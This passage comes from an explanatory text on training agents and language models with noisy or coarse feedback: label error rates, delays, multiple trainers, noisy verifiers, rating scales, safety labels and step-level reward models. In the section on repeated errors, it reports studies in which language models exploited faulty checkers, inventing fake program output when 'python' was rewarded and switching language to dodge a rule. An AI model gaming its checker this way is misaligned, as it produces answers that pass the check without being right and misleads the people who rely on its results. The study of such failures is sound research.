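The designer also needs to know the two rates separately. Someone who knows only that a fifth of the lenient trainer's labels are wrong might use 0.2 for both. This divides every label by 0.6 and leaves pacing ahead, at 3.86 to 3.61. To measure the rates, the designer needs a set of actions whose correct labels they already know.

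Even with accurate rates, the correction can fail if the errors depend on the state. Suppose the trainer makes mistakes only about backward steps from the cell next to the goal, and marks 30% of those steps as good. Averaged over the three cells, *f* is 0.1. Correcting with 0.1 moves the average label for that step from −0.4 to −0.56, when it should be −1. Pacing in front of the goal then earns 1.81, while finishing earns 1.

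### Late, missing and misread labels

Delay can also make correct labels wrong. In *DQN-TAMER*, Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018) used a simulated trainer whose labels arrived one step late 60% of the time and two steps late 10% of the time. A program that assigns every label to the latest action would therefore give 70% of them to the wrong action.

How much this matters depends on how good the agent is. Suppose it gets half its steps right, in no particular order. A misplaced label then has the wrong sign half the time, so *e* and *f* are both 0.35 and the average labels only shrink toward zero. If the agent gets 90% of its steps right, *e* falls to 0.07 but *f* rises to 0.63, because most bad steps come right after good ones. The average label for a bad step is then +0.26, as if the trainer were very lenient, even though the trainer judges every step correctly.

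DQN-TAMER spreads each label over the last three steps. Like Knox and Stone's most successful method, it adds predicted labels to the action values only when choosing an action, but it uses one neural network to predict the labels and another to estimate the action values. The weight on the labels shrinks by 0.01% per step, so it halves about every 7,000 steps.

Arakawa and colleagues tested how delayed labels, rare labels and the trainer's departure affect learning in a maze of 64 cells and in a game where a taxi has to fetch and deliver a passenger. They ran each method 30 times, and DQN-TAMER did best overall. Adding labels to the game's reward worked better than using the reward alone when the labels arrived on time, but this advantage disappeared when they were delayed. Making labels rarer hurt every method, especially Deep TAMER. When the trainer left after 30 episodes, Deep TAMER stopped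 improving, while DQN-TAMER continued to learn from the game.

The simulated trainer also ignored walls. It labeled a move good if it brought the agent closer to the goal, measured in rows and columns. If the only route led away from the goal for a few steps, the trainer would have labeled those steps bad every time. An agent can recover from such labels if their influence fades and the environment provides its own reward.

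Arakawa and colleagues also built a small robot car that learned to get through a real maze from a person's facial expressions. A neural network read the face through a camera and counted a happy expression as +1 and expressions such as anger or disgust as −1. It got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, and the car still learned. If the network misread happy and unhappy faces equally often, the formula predicts that the errors would shrink the average label by 30% and do no other harm. But the 15% figure doesn't show whether it misread one kind of face more often, and there was no comparison run without the errors.

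Labels read from brain signals can be less accurate, since Kim's classifier was barely better than chance for some people. If such a classifier is right 60% of the time after both good and bad actions, *e* and *f* are both 0.4, and the average label is a fifth of what it would be without errors.

### Asking several trainers

If trainers make different mistakes, they can correct one another. In *MTIRL* (2022), Guo, Norman and Gerding combine good-or-bad labels from several trainers and learn which trainers to trust. A trainer's trust is

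(agreements + 1) / (agreements + disagreements + 2),

where an agreement is a label that matched the system's final decision. A new trainer starts at 0.5. Decisions that the system was unsure about count for less.

Suppose trainer A has agreed with the system 8 times out of 8, and trainers B and C have each agreed 5 times out of 8. Their trust is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. A now marks an action good, and B and C mark it bad. If trust is the probability of being right, the odds that the action is good are

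(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4 to 1,

or a probability of 80%. A vote weighted by trust would give "good" only 0.9 out of 2.1, or 43%. The system blends the two numbers and relies less on the vote as it learns more about the trainers. Here the vote has a weight of 0.2, so the result is 73% and the system rewards the action.

The system stores the labels for each action and may request another label if the agent repeats the action. It is more likely to do so when the decision on whether the action is good or bad is less certain. At 73% certainty, the chance of another request is 55%.

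Guo and colleagues tested this with five simulated trainers in a grid of 100 cells, some of which were cliffs. When the trainers were right 70% of the time on average, agents with all five came about 90% of the way to the best policy, while agents with one trainer came about 70% of the way. A version that never asked again took almost twice as many training steps when trainers were less than 80% accurate, because wrong labels trapped the agent in loops. Asking after every action took about ten times as many questions and gave worse policies over most of the range.

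Much of the gain over one trainer probably comes from having five labels instead of one. If five trainers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, a simple majority is right 84% of the time. But learning which trainers are reliable also seems to help. In a separate test with 50 trainers of varying reliability, the blended method was nearly always more accurate than a simple majority.

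However, the system has no correct answers to check its decisions against. If most trainers share a misconception, the system's decisions will reflect it. Those trainers will then gain trust because they agree with the decisions, and a trainer who sees the problem will lose trust.

### Filtering out suspect labels

With only one trainer, a program can look for labels that don't fit that trainer's other labels. *CANDERE-COACH* (Li, Das and Taylor, 2024) does this with a classifier that predicts whether the trainer will mark an action good. It first trains the classifier on a few dozen labels known to be correct.

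Suppose the classifier gives an action a 90% chance of a "good" label. A "good" label has a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.11, and a "bad" one has a loss of −ln 0.1 = 2.30. The program sorts each batch of labels by loss. If 30% of labels are wrong, it keeps the 70% with the lowest loss, reverses some of those with the highest loss and drops the rest. It then uses the kept and reversed labels to train both the classifier and the agent, which learns by Deep COACH.

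Li and colleagues took labels from a program with an expert policy and reversed a fixed share of them at random. When 30% of a limited number of labels were wrong, agents trained with their method learned to balance a pole on a cart, to fetch a key and open a door, and to land a simulated spacecraft. Ordinary Deep COACH was unstable or failed. When 40% were wrong, their method still did better than Deep COACH, but its results on the pole task were erratic and it no longer landed the spacecraft reliably.

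Reversing suspect labels was important, because agents that only dropped them never learned to land the spacecraft. The classifier also had to keep learning. In the pole task with 30% of labels wrong, continued training raised the share of correct labels after filtering to about 95%, while a fixed classifier got worse as the agent reached new situations.

When Li and colleagues removed the limit on labels, ordinary Deep COACH eventually learned to balance the pole even when 40% of the labels were wrong. Random errors average out if there are enough labels, so filtering is mainly useful when labels are scarce.

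The method needs more information than most designers have. It assumes that the share of wrong labels is known, and that good and bad actions are equally likely to be mislabeled. It could cope with some mistakes in the initial labels it treated as correct, but performed worse when 30% of those were wrong. A correct label in an unusual situation can also look exactly like a mistake, and the program may then reverse it. Li and colleagues didn't test the method with human trainers.

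### Checkers with known error rates

When an automatic checker replaces the trainer, researchers can control the error rates precisely. In one common way of training language models, a model writes several answers to the same question, a checker gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the program subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. On average, wrong labels multiply an answer's correct reward by 1 − *e* − *f* and add an amount that is the same for every answer, where *e* is now the share of right answers the checker rejects and *f* the share of wrong answers it accepts. Subtracting the group's average removes the added amount, so only the factor 1 − *e* − *f* remains.

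Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested how much the rate of wrong labels matters. They trained a model that could solve 12.8% of a set of programming problems, and reversed the checker's verdicts at chosen rates.

| Right answers rejected (*e*) | Wrong answers accepted (*f*) | 1 − *e* − *f* | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
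| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved when the factor was positive, barely changed when it was zero, and got much worse when it was negative. With the factor at 0.3, accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones, though the difference was only 1.4 points.

Rad and colleagues use a simplified model of training to argue that errors affect only how fast a language model learns, as long as the factor is positive. Their runs were too short to confirm this, and other evidence is against it. In *Noise-corrected GRPO*, El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025) prove that errors make training settle at a lower accuracy if the program also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, as many programs do. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that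 the gap in accuracy persisted with much more computation. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe a model whose training collapsed when 30% of its rewards were reversed, although the factor was still positive, at 0.4.

El Mansouri and colleagues tried the correction for known rates on school mathematics problems. With *e* at 0.4 and *f* at 0.3, a small model reached 62.2% accuracy without the correction, 68.3% with it, and 74.3% with a perfect checker. They then used real reward models as checkers and estimated their error rates on a fifth of the training questions, half of them paired with deliberately wrong answers. One reward model rejected 39% of right answers but accepted only 2% of wrong ones. Correcting for this raised another small model's accuracy from 52.5% to 59.2%.

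The correction does less here than it would in the corridor. Many programs divide each group's rewards by their spread, which cancels the correction completely, so El Mansouri and colleagues left that step out of the runs just described. Subtracting the group average still removed the amount the correction added, so the correction only multiplied the remaining reward by a constant, about 1.7 for the reward model that rejected 39% of right answers. This gives the reward more weight against the penalty for moving away from the starting point. A designer could probably get much the same result by reducing the penalty.

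*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a version that needs only *e*. During training, a small language model rechecks answers that the main checker rejected, to keep a running estimate of how many were right.

How much to trust a single label also depends on how often the agent's actions are good. With the lenient trainer from the corridor, 75% of "good" labels are correct if half the actions are good. If one action in ten is good, as might happen early in training, 25% of "good" labels are correct, compared with 98% of "bad" ones. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found a similar imbalance in three kinds of automatic checker. For example, when a language model checked its own answers to olympiad problems, its rejections were nearly always right, but it caught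 only 9 to 13% of the wrong answers. With such a checker, it makes sense to learn mainly from the rejections.

### Errors that repeat

If a trainer mislabels an action 30% of the time at random, the majority of 11 labels will be wrong about 8% of the time, and the majority of 21 labels about 3% of the time. If the mistake has a consistent cause, more labels don't correct it and only make the reward model more confident. Someone whose view of a pit is blocked will approve of every step towards it. A Tetris trainer who doesn't plan ahead will always mark a placement bad if its benefit comes ten pieces later.

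The correction can't help either when the trainer approves of every action in some state. In that state *e* is 0 and *f* is 1, so 1 − *e* − *f* is 0 and the labels contain no information about which actions are good. Policy shaping has the same problem because it assumes that mistakes are independent. A second trainer helps only if they can see what the first one missed. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which nine leading AI judges shared so many errors that their votes were equivalent to about two independent ones.

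Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied mistakes in the answer keys that checkers use. A wrong key affects every attempt at its question in the same way. Earlier work had suggested that a model could learn nearly as well from keys that were all wrong, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the answers labelled wrong in that work were actually right. With these removed, models trained on wrong keys scored 9 points lower on a standard mathematics test. When half the keys were wrong, algorithms designed to handle noise, including one of Cai and colleagues' corrections, did no better than the ordinary method.

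They found the same problem with human mistakes. In a sample of 600 database questions with answers written by people, 372 needed correcting. Models trained on the original answers were 5 to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

An agent can also learn to exploit a repeated mistake, but not a random one. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained language models to add and subtract decimal numbers and built errors into the checker. When the checker randomly reversed some verdicts, the models learned more slowly but ended up about as accurate. When it rejected every answer written in English, one model switched to Chinese and kept improving.

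Wrongly accepted answers did more damage. When the checker accepted any answer close to the right one, it soon accepted nearly everything, and the models stopped improving. When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the models also failed to reach their full accuracy. When the word was "python", they learned to write text that looked like a program and invent its output. Gupta and Joshi report an accuracy of 0.6% with this checker and 85.6% with a correct one.

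Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference between the two words to what tends to accompany each. Answers beginning with "Certainly" still contained mostly correct working, whereas answers with "python" replaced the working with fake code. The harm also depended on how often the model already used the rewarded phrase. Rare phrases that went with bad answers usually disappeared before the model could learn to exploit them.

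The overall error rate was a poor predictor of how much the wrong labels harmed the models. The checker that accepted near misses allowed them on both sides of the right answer. When Egashira and colleagues restricted it to one side, it made fewer errors at the start of training, but the models ended up worse, probably because they learned to give answers that were too high or too low.

These checkers were fixed programs with deliberate faults. A human trainer might eventually notice the agent repeating some odd behaviour and stop approving of it, but not if the trainer can't see the problem.

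Using a perfect checker on one step in ten mostly kept the models from getting stuck below their full accuracy. For "python", preventing the collapse required a perfect checker on every second step. Even then, in most cases the models kept using whatever the faulty checker rewarded and learned to combine it with correct working.

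## When good and bad are not enough

Labeling actions only "good" or "bad" loses information even when the trainer never makes a mistake. Suppose one Tetris placement clears four lines and another merely does no harm. A consistent trainer marks both good every time, so a model fitted by squared error gives each a reward of 1. The labels reflect the difference only if the trainer is inconsistent, for example if they mark the first placement good 95% of the time and the second 70%.

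A trainer also can't record a tie, a doubt or a mixed judgement. If two placements are equally good, a program like FRESH will still treat one as better. A trainer who can't tell whether an action was good has to guess or give no label. If a robot crosses a room quickly but brushes past a child, a "bad" label could teach it to keep its distance from people or to move slowly. Some researchers add a third label, "neutral", for the reasoning steps of language models, but this helps only partly. "Neutral" could mean that the action was average, that the trainer was unsure, or that the good and bad points cancelled out.

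*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (2022) points out that two-valued labels are also hard to extend to new situations. Suppose a robot's safety margin falls in a straight line as it speeds up, from 3 at one metre per second to 1 at two. A program can work out from those two numbers that the margin reaches zero at 2.5 metres per second. If it had only the label "safe" for each speed, it couldn't tell whether the limit was 2.5 or 10.

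### Four labels instead of two

One way to stop an agent pacing in front of its goal is to give success and failure their own, larger values. Huang, Juan and colleagues (2021) use this approach in GAIRL, the method presented in *GAN-Based Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration and Human Evaluative Feedback*. The trainer's label is worth +*N* if the agent reaches the goal, +1 for a good action, −1 for a bad action and −*N* if the agent fails. A neural network learns to predict the labels by minimising squared error, and its last layer keeps every prediction between −*N* and *N*.

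The labels supply only part of the reward. The rest comes from demonstrations, through an existing method called generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the demonstrator's steps from the agent's, and a step earns more the more it resembles the demonstrator's. An agent trained this way seldom outperforms its demonstrator, and Huang and colleagues wanted the labels to take it further. The full reward is

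reward = demonstration reward + α × predicted label,

where α is now a mixing weight. In the first stage of training α is small, so the agent mostly imitates. Once the discriminator is about 99% accurate, the program stops updating it, raises α and trains the agent on the sum.

To save the trainer work, the program labels every demonstrated step +1. Each task had ten demonstrations of about 200 steps, so the network started with roughly 2,000 automatic +1 labels. The demonstrators were programs trained on the task's true score, and in most cases they were deliberately imperfect, so some poor actions must have been labeled +1.

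| Task | What the agent has to do | *N* | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Balance a pole on a cart | 2 | 1 |
| Mountain Car | Climb out of a valley | 6 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | Land a spacecraft | 5 | 1 |
| Inverted Double Pendulum | Balance a jointed pole | 4 | 0.5 |
| Hopper | Move forward on one leg | 5 | 0.5 |
| HalfCheetah | Run forward on two legs | 5 | 0.5 |

Huang and colleagues varied the weight on the labels from 0.1 to 1. In the first three tasks, a larger weight gave better final performance. In the other three, performance improved up to a weight of 0.5, then levelled off in Inverted Double Pendulum and fell in Hopper and HalfCheetah. With the best weight, GAIRL agents did as well as possible, or nearly so, in all six tasks, even when the demonstrations were poor. Agents trained on the labels alone also mastered Cart Pole, though more slowly. In Hopper and HalfCheetah,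 they ended up far worse than the demonstrator. Labels and demonstrations therefore seem to compensate for each other's weaknesses.

The results are less impressive than they look, because Huang and colleagues chose each α using the agent's true score, which a designer who needs human labels wouldn't have. The paper's first authors did all the labelling, and each task had only three random seeds. Huang and colleagues also didn't train an agent on plain +1 and −1 labels, so we can't tell whether the two extra values helped.

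In the corridor, at a discount factor of 0.9, the lenient trainer's agent preferred pacing in front of the goal, for a return of 1.68, to finishing for 0.8. With the extra values, a bonus of 2 for reaching the goal would make it prefer finishing. But an agent praised for waiting would still never finish unless *N* exceeded 10. GAIRL's demonstration reward makes this worse because it is positive on every step under Huang and colleagues' definition.

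### How much a success is worth

The designer chooses *N*, and it can determine what the agent does even when the labels stay the same. Suppose an agent can try a risky move that ends the episode, with an 80% chance of success and a 20% chance of failure. The move is worth

0.8*N* − 0.2*N* = 0.6*N*.

The agent can instead play safe, which earns five more "good" labels and no final bonus. Without discounting, this is worth 5, so the agent gambles if *N* is above 8.3.

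At *N* = 6, the gamble is worth 3.6 and the agent plays safe. At *N* = 10, it is worth 6 and the agent takes the risk, even though the trainer has pressed the same keys. In effect, *N* sets how many ordinary good steps a success is worth, a value judgement the trainer never made. All of GAIRL's values of *N* are below 8.3, so an agent using any of them would play safe. Plain good-or-bad labels involve the same kind of judgement, because they set *N* to 1, and the agent would then prefer five good steps to a certain success.

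Other settings also change the threshold. With a discount factor of 0.9, the five labels are worth 4.10 and the agent gambles once *N* exceeds 6.8. If the reward for failure is −3*N* instead of −*N*, the threshold is 25. If each step also earns 0.5 from the demonstrations, the threshold is 11.7 when α is 1 and 15 when α is 0.5, because the safe option lasts four steps longer. Lowering the weight on the labels therefore makes this agent more cautious, which a designer tuning α for performance might not expect.

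A designer could estimate *N* by asking the trainer which gambles they would accept. If the trainer would accept an 80% chance of success but refuse a 70% chance, *N* lies between 8.3 and 12.5. But this requires the trainer to compare two options, and a label on a single action can't provide the same information.

### Scores from 0 to 10

A trainer can also give stronger feedback by pressing a key several times, as the Tetris trainers did. The designer then doesn't have to set the largest value in advance, but must assume that three presses mean three times as much as one. The total also depends on how much time the trainer has to press. In a fast task such as Mountain Car, the second and third presses may be partly credited to later actions. A program that fits the size of the totals can also make mistakes, as when MacGlashan and colleagues' robot abandoned a correct action after a single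 press.

A score avoids the problem of timing, though Arzate Cruz and Igarashi warn that the numbers people give usually make poor rewards. In *From "Thumbs Up" to "10 out of 10"*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) compared scores with good-or-bad labels on single actions. Ninety online workers watched 200 clips, each showing one action by a robot arm trying to press a button. Half of the workers marked each action good or bad, and the other half scored it from 0 to 10. The workers weren't told that the last 100 clips repeated the first 100.

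| Response | Same answer the second time |
|---|---|
| Good or bad | 76.3% |
| Score, exactly the same | 25.2% |
| Score, within 1 point | 58.2% |
| Score, within 2 points | 77.7% |

Allowing a difference of 2 points doesn't make the scores easier to repeat by chance than the labels. Random scores would fall within 2 points of each other about 40% of the time, while random presses of two buttons would match 50% of the time. So the scores seem to be about as reliable as the labels, though not to the nearest point. Scores took hardly any longer to give, and the whole task averaged just under 30 minutes in both groups. Yu and colleagues also found no difference in how well the two kinds of feedback tracked action values, advantages or the ranking of actions.

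They then trained a TAMER agent on each worker's feedback and ran it ten times on the real robot. Agents trained on raw scores, with 5 subtracted so that low scores counted as negative, did no better than agents trained on good-or-bad labels. Their average return was 0.9 lower, on a scale from −50 to 14.

One probable reason is that people use the scale differently. If a worker never scores below 6, subtracting 5 makes even their lowest score positive. Yu and colleagues' remedy, STEADY, splits each person's scores into a high group and a low group that are as far apart as possible. It counts the high group as good and the low group as bad, so a 6 from this worker would probably count as bad. It also gives more weight to scores far from the opposite group.

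Agents trained with STEADY averaged 4.2 points more than agents trained on good-or-bad labels, a significant difference. Simpler ways of converting the scores didn't help. Counting scores above 5 as good did about as well as using raw scores, and counting scores above the worker's recent average as good did worse. The extra values therefore seem useful only after the program has worked out what each person means by them. However, the labels and scores came from different people, and the robot had only one easy task.

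### Ratings as ordered classes

Using scores as numbers makes the step from 3 to 5 equal to the step from 5 to 7, but people may not use them that way. In *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, White, Wu and colleagues (2023) assume only that the rating classes have an order, such as bad, neutral and good. A person rates a short video of the agent's behaviour rather than a single action, and the program fits a reward function so that its discounted total over the video predicts the rating.

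The program rescales these totals so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, and divides the range into classes with boundaries *B*₀ = 0, *B*₁, *B*₂ and so on up to 1. If a video's rescaled total is *R*, the probability that the person puts it in class *i* is proportional to

e^(−*k* (*R* − *Bᵢ*)(*R* − *Bᵢ*₊₁)),

where *k* reflects how consistent the person is. The exponent is positive when *R* lies inside the class and negative when it lies outside. Take three classes with boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7, and *k* = 30. A video with a total of 0.5 has a 97% chance of a "neutral" rating. At 0.65 the chance is 74%, with nearly all the rest going to "good".

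The program, not the designer, sets the boundaries, using the number of videos given each rating. If somebody rates 20 of 100 videos bad, it puts the first boundary between the 20th and 21st lowest totals. A strict rater and a lenient one who would put the videos in the same order can therefore lead to the same reward function.

To find out how many classes work best, one of the paper's authors rated a simulated running robot using two to eight classes, three times for each number of classes. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. The study also tested 20 people who had not worked on the method, but gave them only two classes, so it doesn't show that ordinary users benefit from more. In 30 minutes, these people gave an average of 14.0 good-or-bad labels a minute, and 8.7 comparisons a minute when choosing between pairs of videos. Agents trained on the labels did as well as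 or better than those trained on the comparisons. People found labeling less demanding, although they liked the two methods equally.

*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) identifies a flaw in this way of fitting ratings. The formula gives a rating its highest probability when the total lies in the middle of its class, so fitting pulls the totals of all videos with the same rating towards one value. In the example, a "neutral" video whose true total is 0.65 fits better if the program gives it a total of 0.5. The best-fitting reward function may therefore differ from the one the person has in mind, even when the ratings are perfect.

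R4, a method from Kharyal and colleagues, uses only the order of the classes. It draws one piece of behaviour from each class, ranks them by predicted total reward, and penalises the mean squared difference between rank and class. If the classes are 1, 2 and 0 and the predicted ranks are 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. Assuming the person never misrates anything, Kharyal and colleagues prove that this loss allows every reward function that puts the classes in the right order, and no others. With two classes, R4 compares a good piece of behaviour with a bad one.

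In simulation, R4 matched or beat White and colleagues' method and three methods based on comparisons. Eight people then gave 100 ratings in each of one or two tasks, and agents trained on those ratings also did better with R4. The raters could choose how many classes to use, and they chose between 4 and 12. Some put only one example in a class. Fixing the number of classes in advance will probably not suit everyone.

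The order still doesn't determine whether the agent gambles. Suppose a person rates success above five good steps, and five good steps above failure. Any *N* above 5 fits those ratings, but the agent plays safe if *N* is 6 and gambles if it is 10. Nothing in R4 favors either value, so the choice between them depends on details such as how the network was initialized.

### Using the gaps between scores

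Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores*, use part of the information that R4 discards. A teacher scores whole episodes from 0 to 10, and the program turns the scores into comparisons. A hundred scores give 4,950 pairs, instead of the hundred pairs the teacher would produce by making a hundred comparisons directly. The interface also shows the teacher similar episodes they have already scored, as a baseline for each new score, and lets them change old scores.

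The program trusts a pair more when the gap between its scores is wider. If the gap is *g*, the target probability that the higher-scored episode is better is

1 − 1 / (2 (*g* + 2)²).

The target is 99% for a score gap of 5 and 94% for a gap of 1. Liu and colleagues write that it approaches 50% for similar scores, but with their setting it never falls below 87.5%. The 94% target is probably too high for a one-point gap, since Yu and colleagues' workers changed their own scores by more than a point about 42% of the time. Whole episodes may be easier to score consistently than single actions.

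In simulated walking and manipulation tasks, agents trained on scores needed less feedback to learn well than agents trained on comparisons. Most of the scores came from a program that converted the true return to the 0-to-10 scale. These scores were precise and consistent, so they suited the method better than human scores would. However, Liu and colleagues also added noise in some tests and ran a trial with people.

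In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), people saw two trajectories and used a slider to show how much better one was than the other. Robots learned significantly more from the slider ratings than from a simple choice between the two trajectories, though users found the simple choice slightly easier.

### Separate labels for safety

For the robot that was fast but dangerous, the trainer could judge performance and safety separately. Adding more values to a single scale wouldn't help, because a low score might mean that the robot was slow, unsafe, or a little of both.

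Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, tuned a four-legged robot that had to walk between obstacles. Each "action" was a combination of four controller settings rather than a single movement. In every round the robot tried three new combinations, and the user both compared them for performance and marked each one safe or unsafe.

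The program uses both answers to estimate a single utility function, *r*, with a threshold at 0. The comparisons show which settings have higher utility, and the labels show which are above the threshold. The program tries only settings whose estimated utility, minus half a standard deviation for uncertainty, is above 0. After 30 rounds in simulation, 7 indoors, and 3 outdoors, the robot walked between the obstacles. Settings based on worst-case calculations had kept the simulated robot safe but prevented it from making progress, while the learned settings allowed minor safety violations.

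However, a single utility function can't represent the two criteria separately. Every safe setting has to rank above every unsafe one, so a robot that barely moves ranks above a fast one that once came slightly too close to an obstacle. This order is built into the model whether or not the user agrees with it.

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (2024) uses an evaluator's feedback to train a cost function, separate from the reward, that is 1 for an unsafe action and 0 for a safe one. The agent then maximises its task reward while keeping its expected total cost below a limit the designer sets.

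In the gamble, suppose failure means a crash, which the cost function counts as 1, and the limit is 0.1 per episode. The risky move leads to a crash 20% of the time, so the agent can take it in at most half of its episodes, however large *N* is. The limit is still a choice about values, but people can debate "one crash in ten episodes" more easily than "*N* = 8". The cost function still has only two values, so a scratch and a serious injury both count as 1.

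The evaluator can use comparisons instead of safe-or-unsafe labels. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns the constraint from comparisons and tests this approach on simulated robots, driving and language models.

### Ratings against other kinds of feedback

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest comparison in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. They fitted reward functions to six kinds of simulated feedback in ten tasks, mostly robot movement or driving, and trained agents with those functions. The six kinds were ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, descriptions that gave a reward to a group of similar state-action pairs, and comparisons between such groups.

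In every task, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice for training language models. The two kinds based on groups generally did best, though demonstrations were best in one swimming task. When Metz and colleagues added noise, the rewards fitted to ratings and comparisons moved further from the true reward than those fitted to descriptions.

How the feedback was generated may explain part of this ranking. Each description contained the average true reward of its group, which no human trainer could supply. Each rating was a true return rounded to one of ten levels. Each dataset contained 10,000 pieces of feedback, far more than one person would give. None of them were good-or-bad labels.

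More surprisingly, a fitted reward could be close to the true one and still train a poor agent. In a task with a four-legged robot, the fitted rewards tracked the true reward closely, but agents trained on them did much worse than agents trained on the true reward. With a simulated humanoid, the match was weaker, yet the agents did nearly as well as the experts. So a designer who wants to know whether ten values are better than two has to train agents on both, not just check which reward model predicts better.

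Metz and colleagues also averaged the six fitted reward functions, hoping that each would make up for the others' weaknesses. In HalfCheetah, agents trained on the average did as well as agents trained on the best single kind of feedback. In a walking task, they did no better than agents trained on a typical single kind, and sometimes worse.

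## Labels on the reasoning steps and answers of language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. People don't label single tokens, so the designer has to decide how much text counts as one action. In a worked solution to a mathematics problem, the action is usually one reasoning step, often a single line, and the state is the problem and all earlier steps. In a code editor, the action can be one suggested edit. In a chat, it is usually the whole answer, which the designer can treat as a one-step episode.

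A "bad" label on a whole answer doesn't show where the answer went wrong. Labels on individual steps do, but the designer then has to combine several numbers into one reward, and the model can again get more reward by taking more steps.

### Three labels for each step

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected the best-known set of step labels, with about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions written by a model based on GPT-4. They told labellers to mark a step positive if it was correct and moved the solution forward, neutral if it was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and negative otherwise. Elsewhere they describe "neutral" as a label for ambiguous steps, such as subtly misleading ones. Labellers saw the correct final answer but no worked solution.

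At first, labellers judged several possible next steps, and the solution continued from one they had approved. Some solutions ran on through many neutral steps that sounded sensible but made no progress. Later, labellers marked the steps of complete solutions, stopping at the first negative one. Lightman and colleagues mostly chose solutions that the current classifier rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, because the classifier had to be wrong about at least one step in each. In smaller tests with a model as the labeller, one label with this kind of selection was as useful as about 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions. Singh and colleagues' robot chose its questions in much the same way.

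The classifier reads a solution and predicts, after each step, how likely each of the three labels is. Researchers call such a classifier a process reward model. Suppose it gives these probabilities for a solution with four steps:

| Step | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Score if neutral counts as good | Score if neutral counts as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
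| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Product | | | | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Minimum | | | | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The product of the step scores estimates the probability that every step is good, and the minimum is the score of the weakest step. The weakest step is the third if neutral counts as good, and the second if neutral counts as bad.

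The two scores can also rank solutions differently. Another four-step solution that scores 0.90 on every step has a product of 0.66 and a minimum of 0.90, so it ranks below the solution in the table by product but above it by minimum. The product also penalises length. Twenty steps at 0.98 give a product of 0.67, about the same as four steps at 0.90.

It made little difference whether neutral labels counted as good or bad, or whether the step scores were combined by taking their product or their minimum. Lightman and colleagues generated 1,860 solutions to each test problem and had the classifier pick one. With neutral counted as good, the classifier picked a correct solution for 78.2% of problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum. With neutral counted as bad, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%.

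They also trained a classifier only on whether the final answer was right. On recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the step classifier picked a correct one 72.9% of the time and the final-answer classifier 63.8%. The two classifiers had different training data, but step labels also gave better results when smaller classifiers were trained on identical solutions.

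These experiments tested only how well the classifier chooses among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use its scores as reward to train the model that wrote the solutions.

### Step labels made by machines

Human step labels are expensive, so most later work replaced the labellers. One method, Monte Carlo estimation, has a model finish the solution many times from a given step and counts how often it reaches the right answer. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) turns these success rates into good-or-bad labels for the steps of a program that writes software tests. The first step is good if the success rate after it is at least 0.5. For later steps, the rule usually compares the success rates before and after the step.

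A success rate is closer to an action value than to a judgement of correctness. Suppose the first step on a hard problem is correct, but the model goes on to reach the right answer in only 3 of 8 attempts. The rate is 0.375, so the step gets a "bad" label. Conversely, a wrong step can get a "good" label if the model usually corrects the error later. Comparing the rate after a step with the rate before it brings the label closer to an advantage. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, notes that a step score can serve as either a reward or a value, and that some methods use the advantage to measure progress.

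When people checked 450 of the labels in the software-testing project, they corrected 46, or about 10%. They could see the machine's label while checking, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

Another method uses a stronger language model to label each step. *PRO-Step* (2026) does this for models that search documents before answering a question. The researchers labelled 50 of these searches themselves, and their labels matched the model's on 84% of steps. A second check, by a frontier model, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.82 for answers, 0.52 for searches and only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether a thought added anything useful. Reasoning steps made up only a tenth of the sample, but nearly every step in mathematics is a reasoning step.

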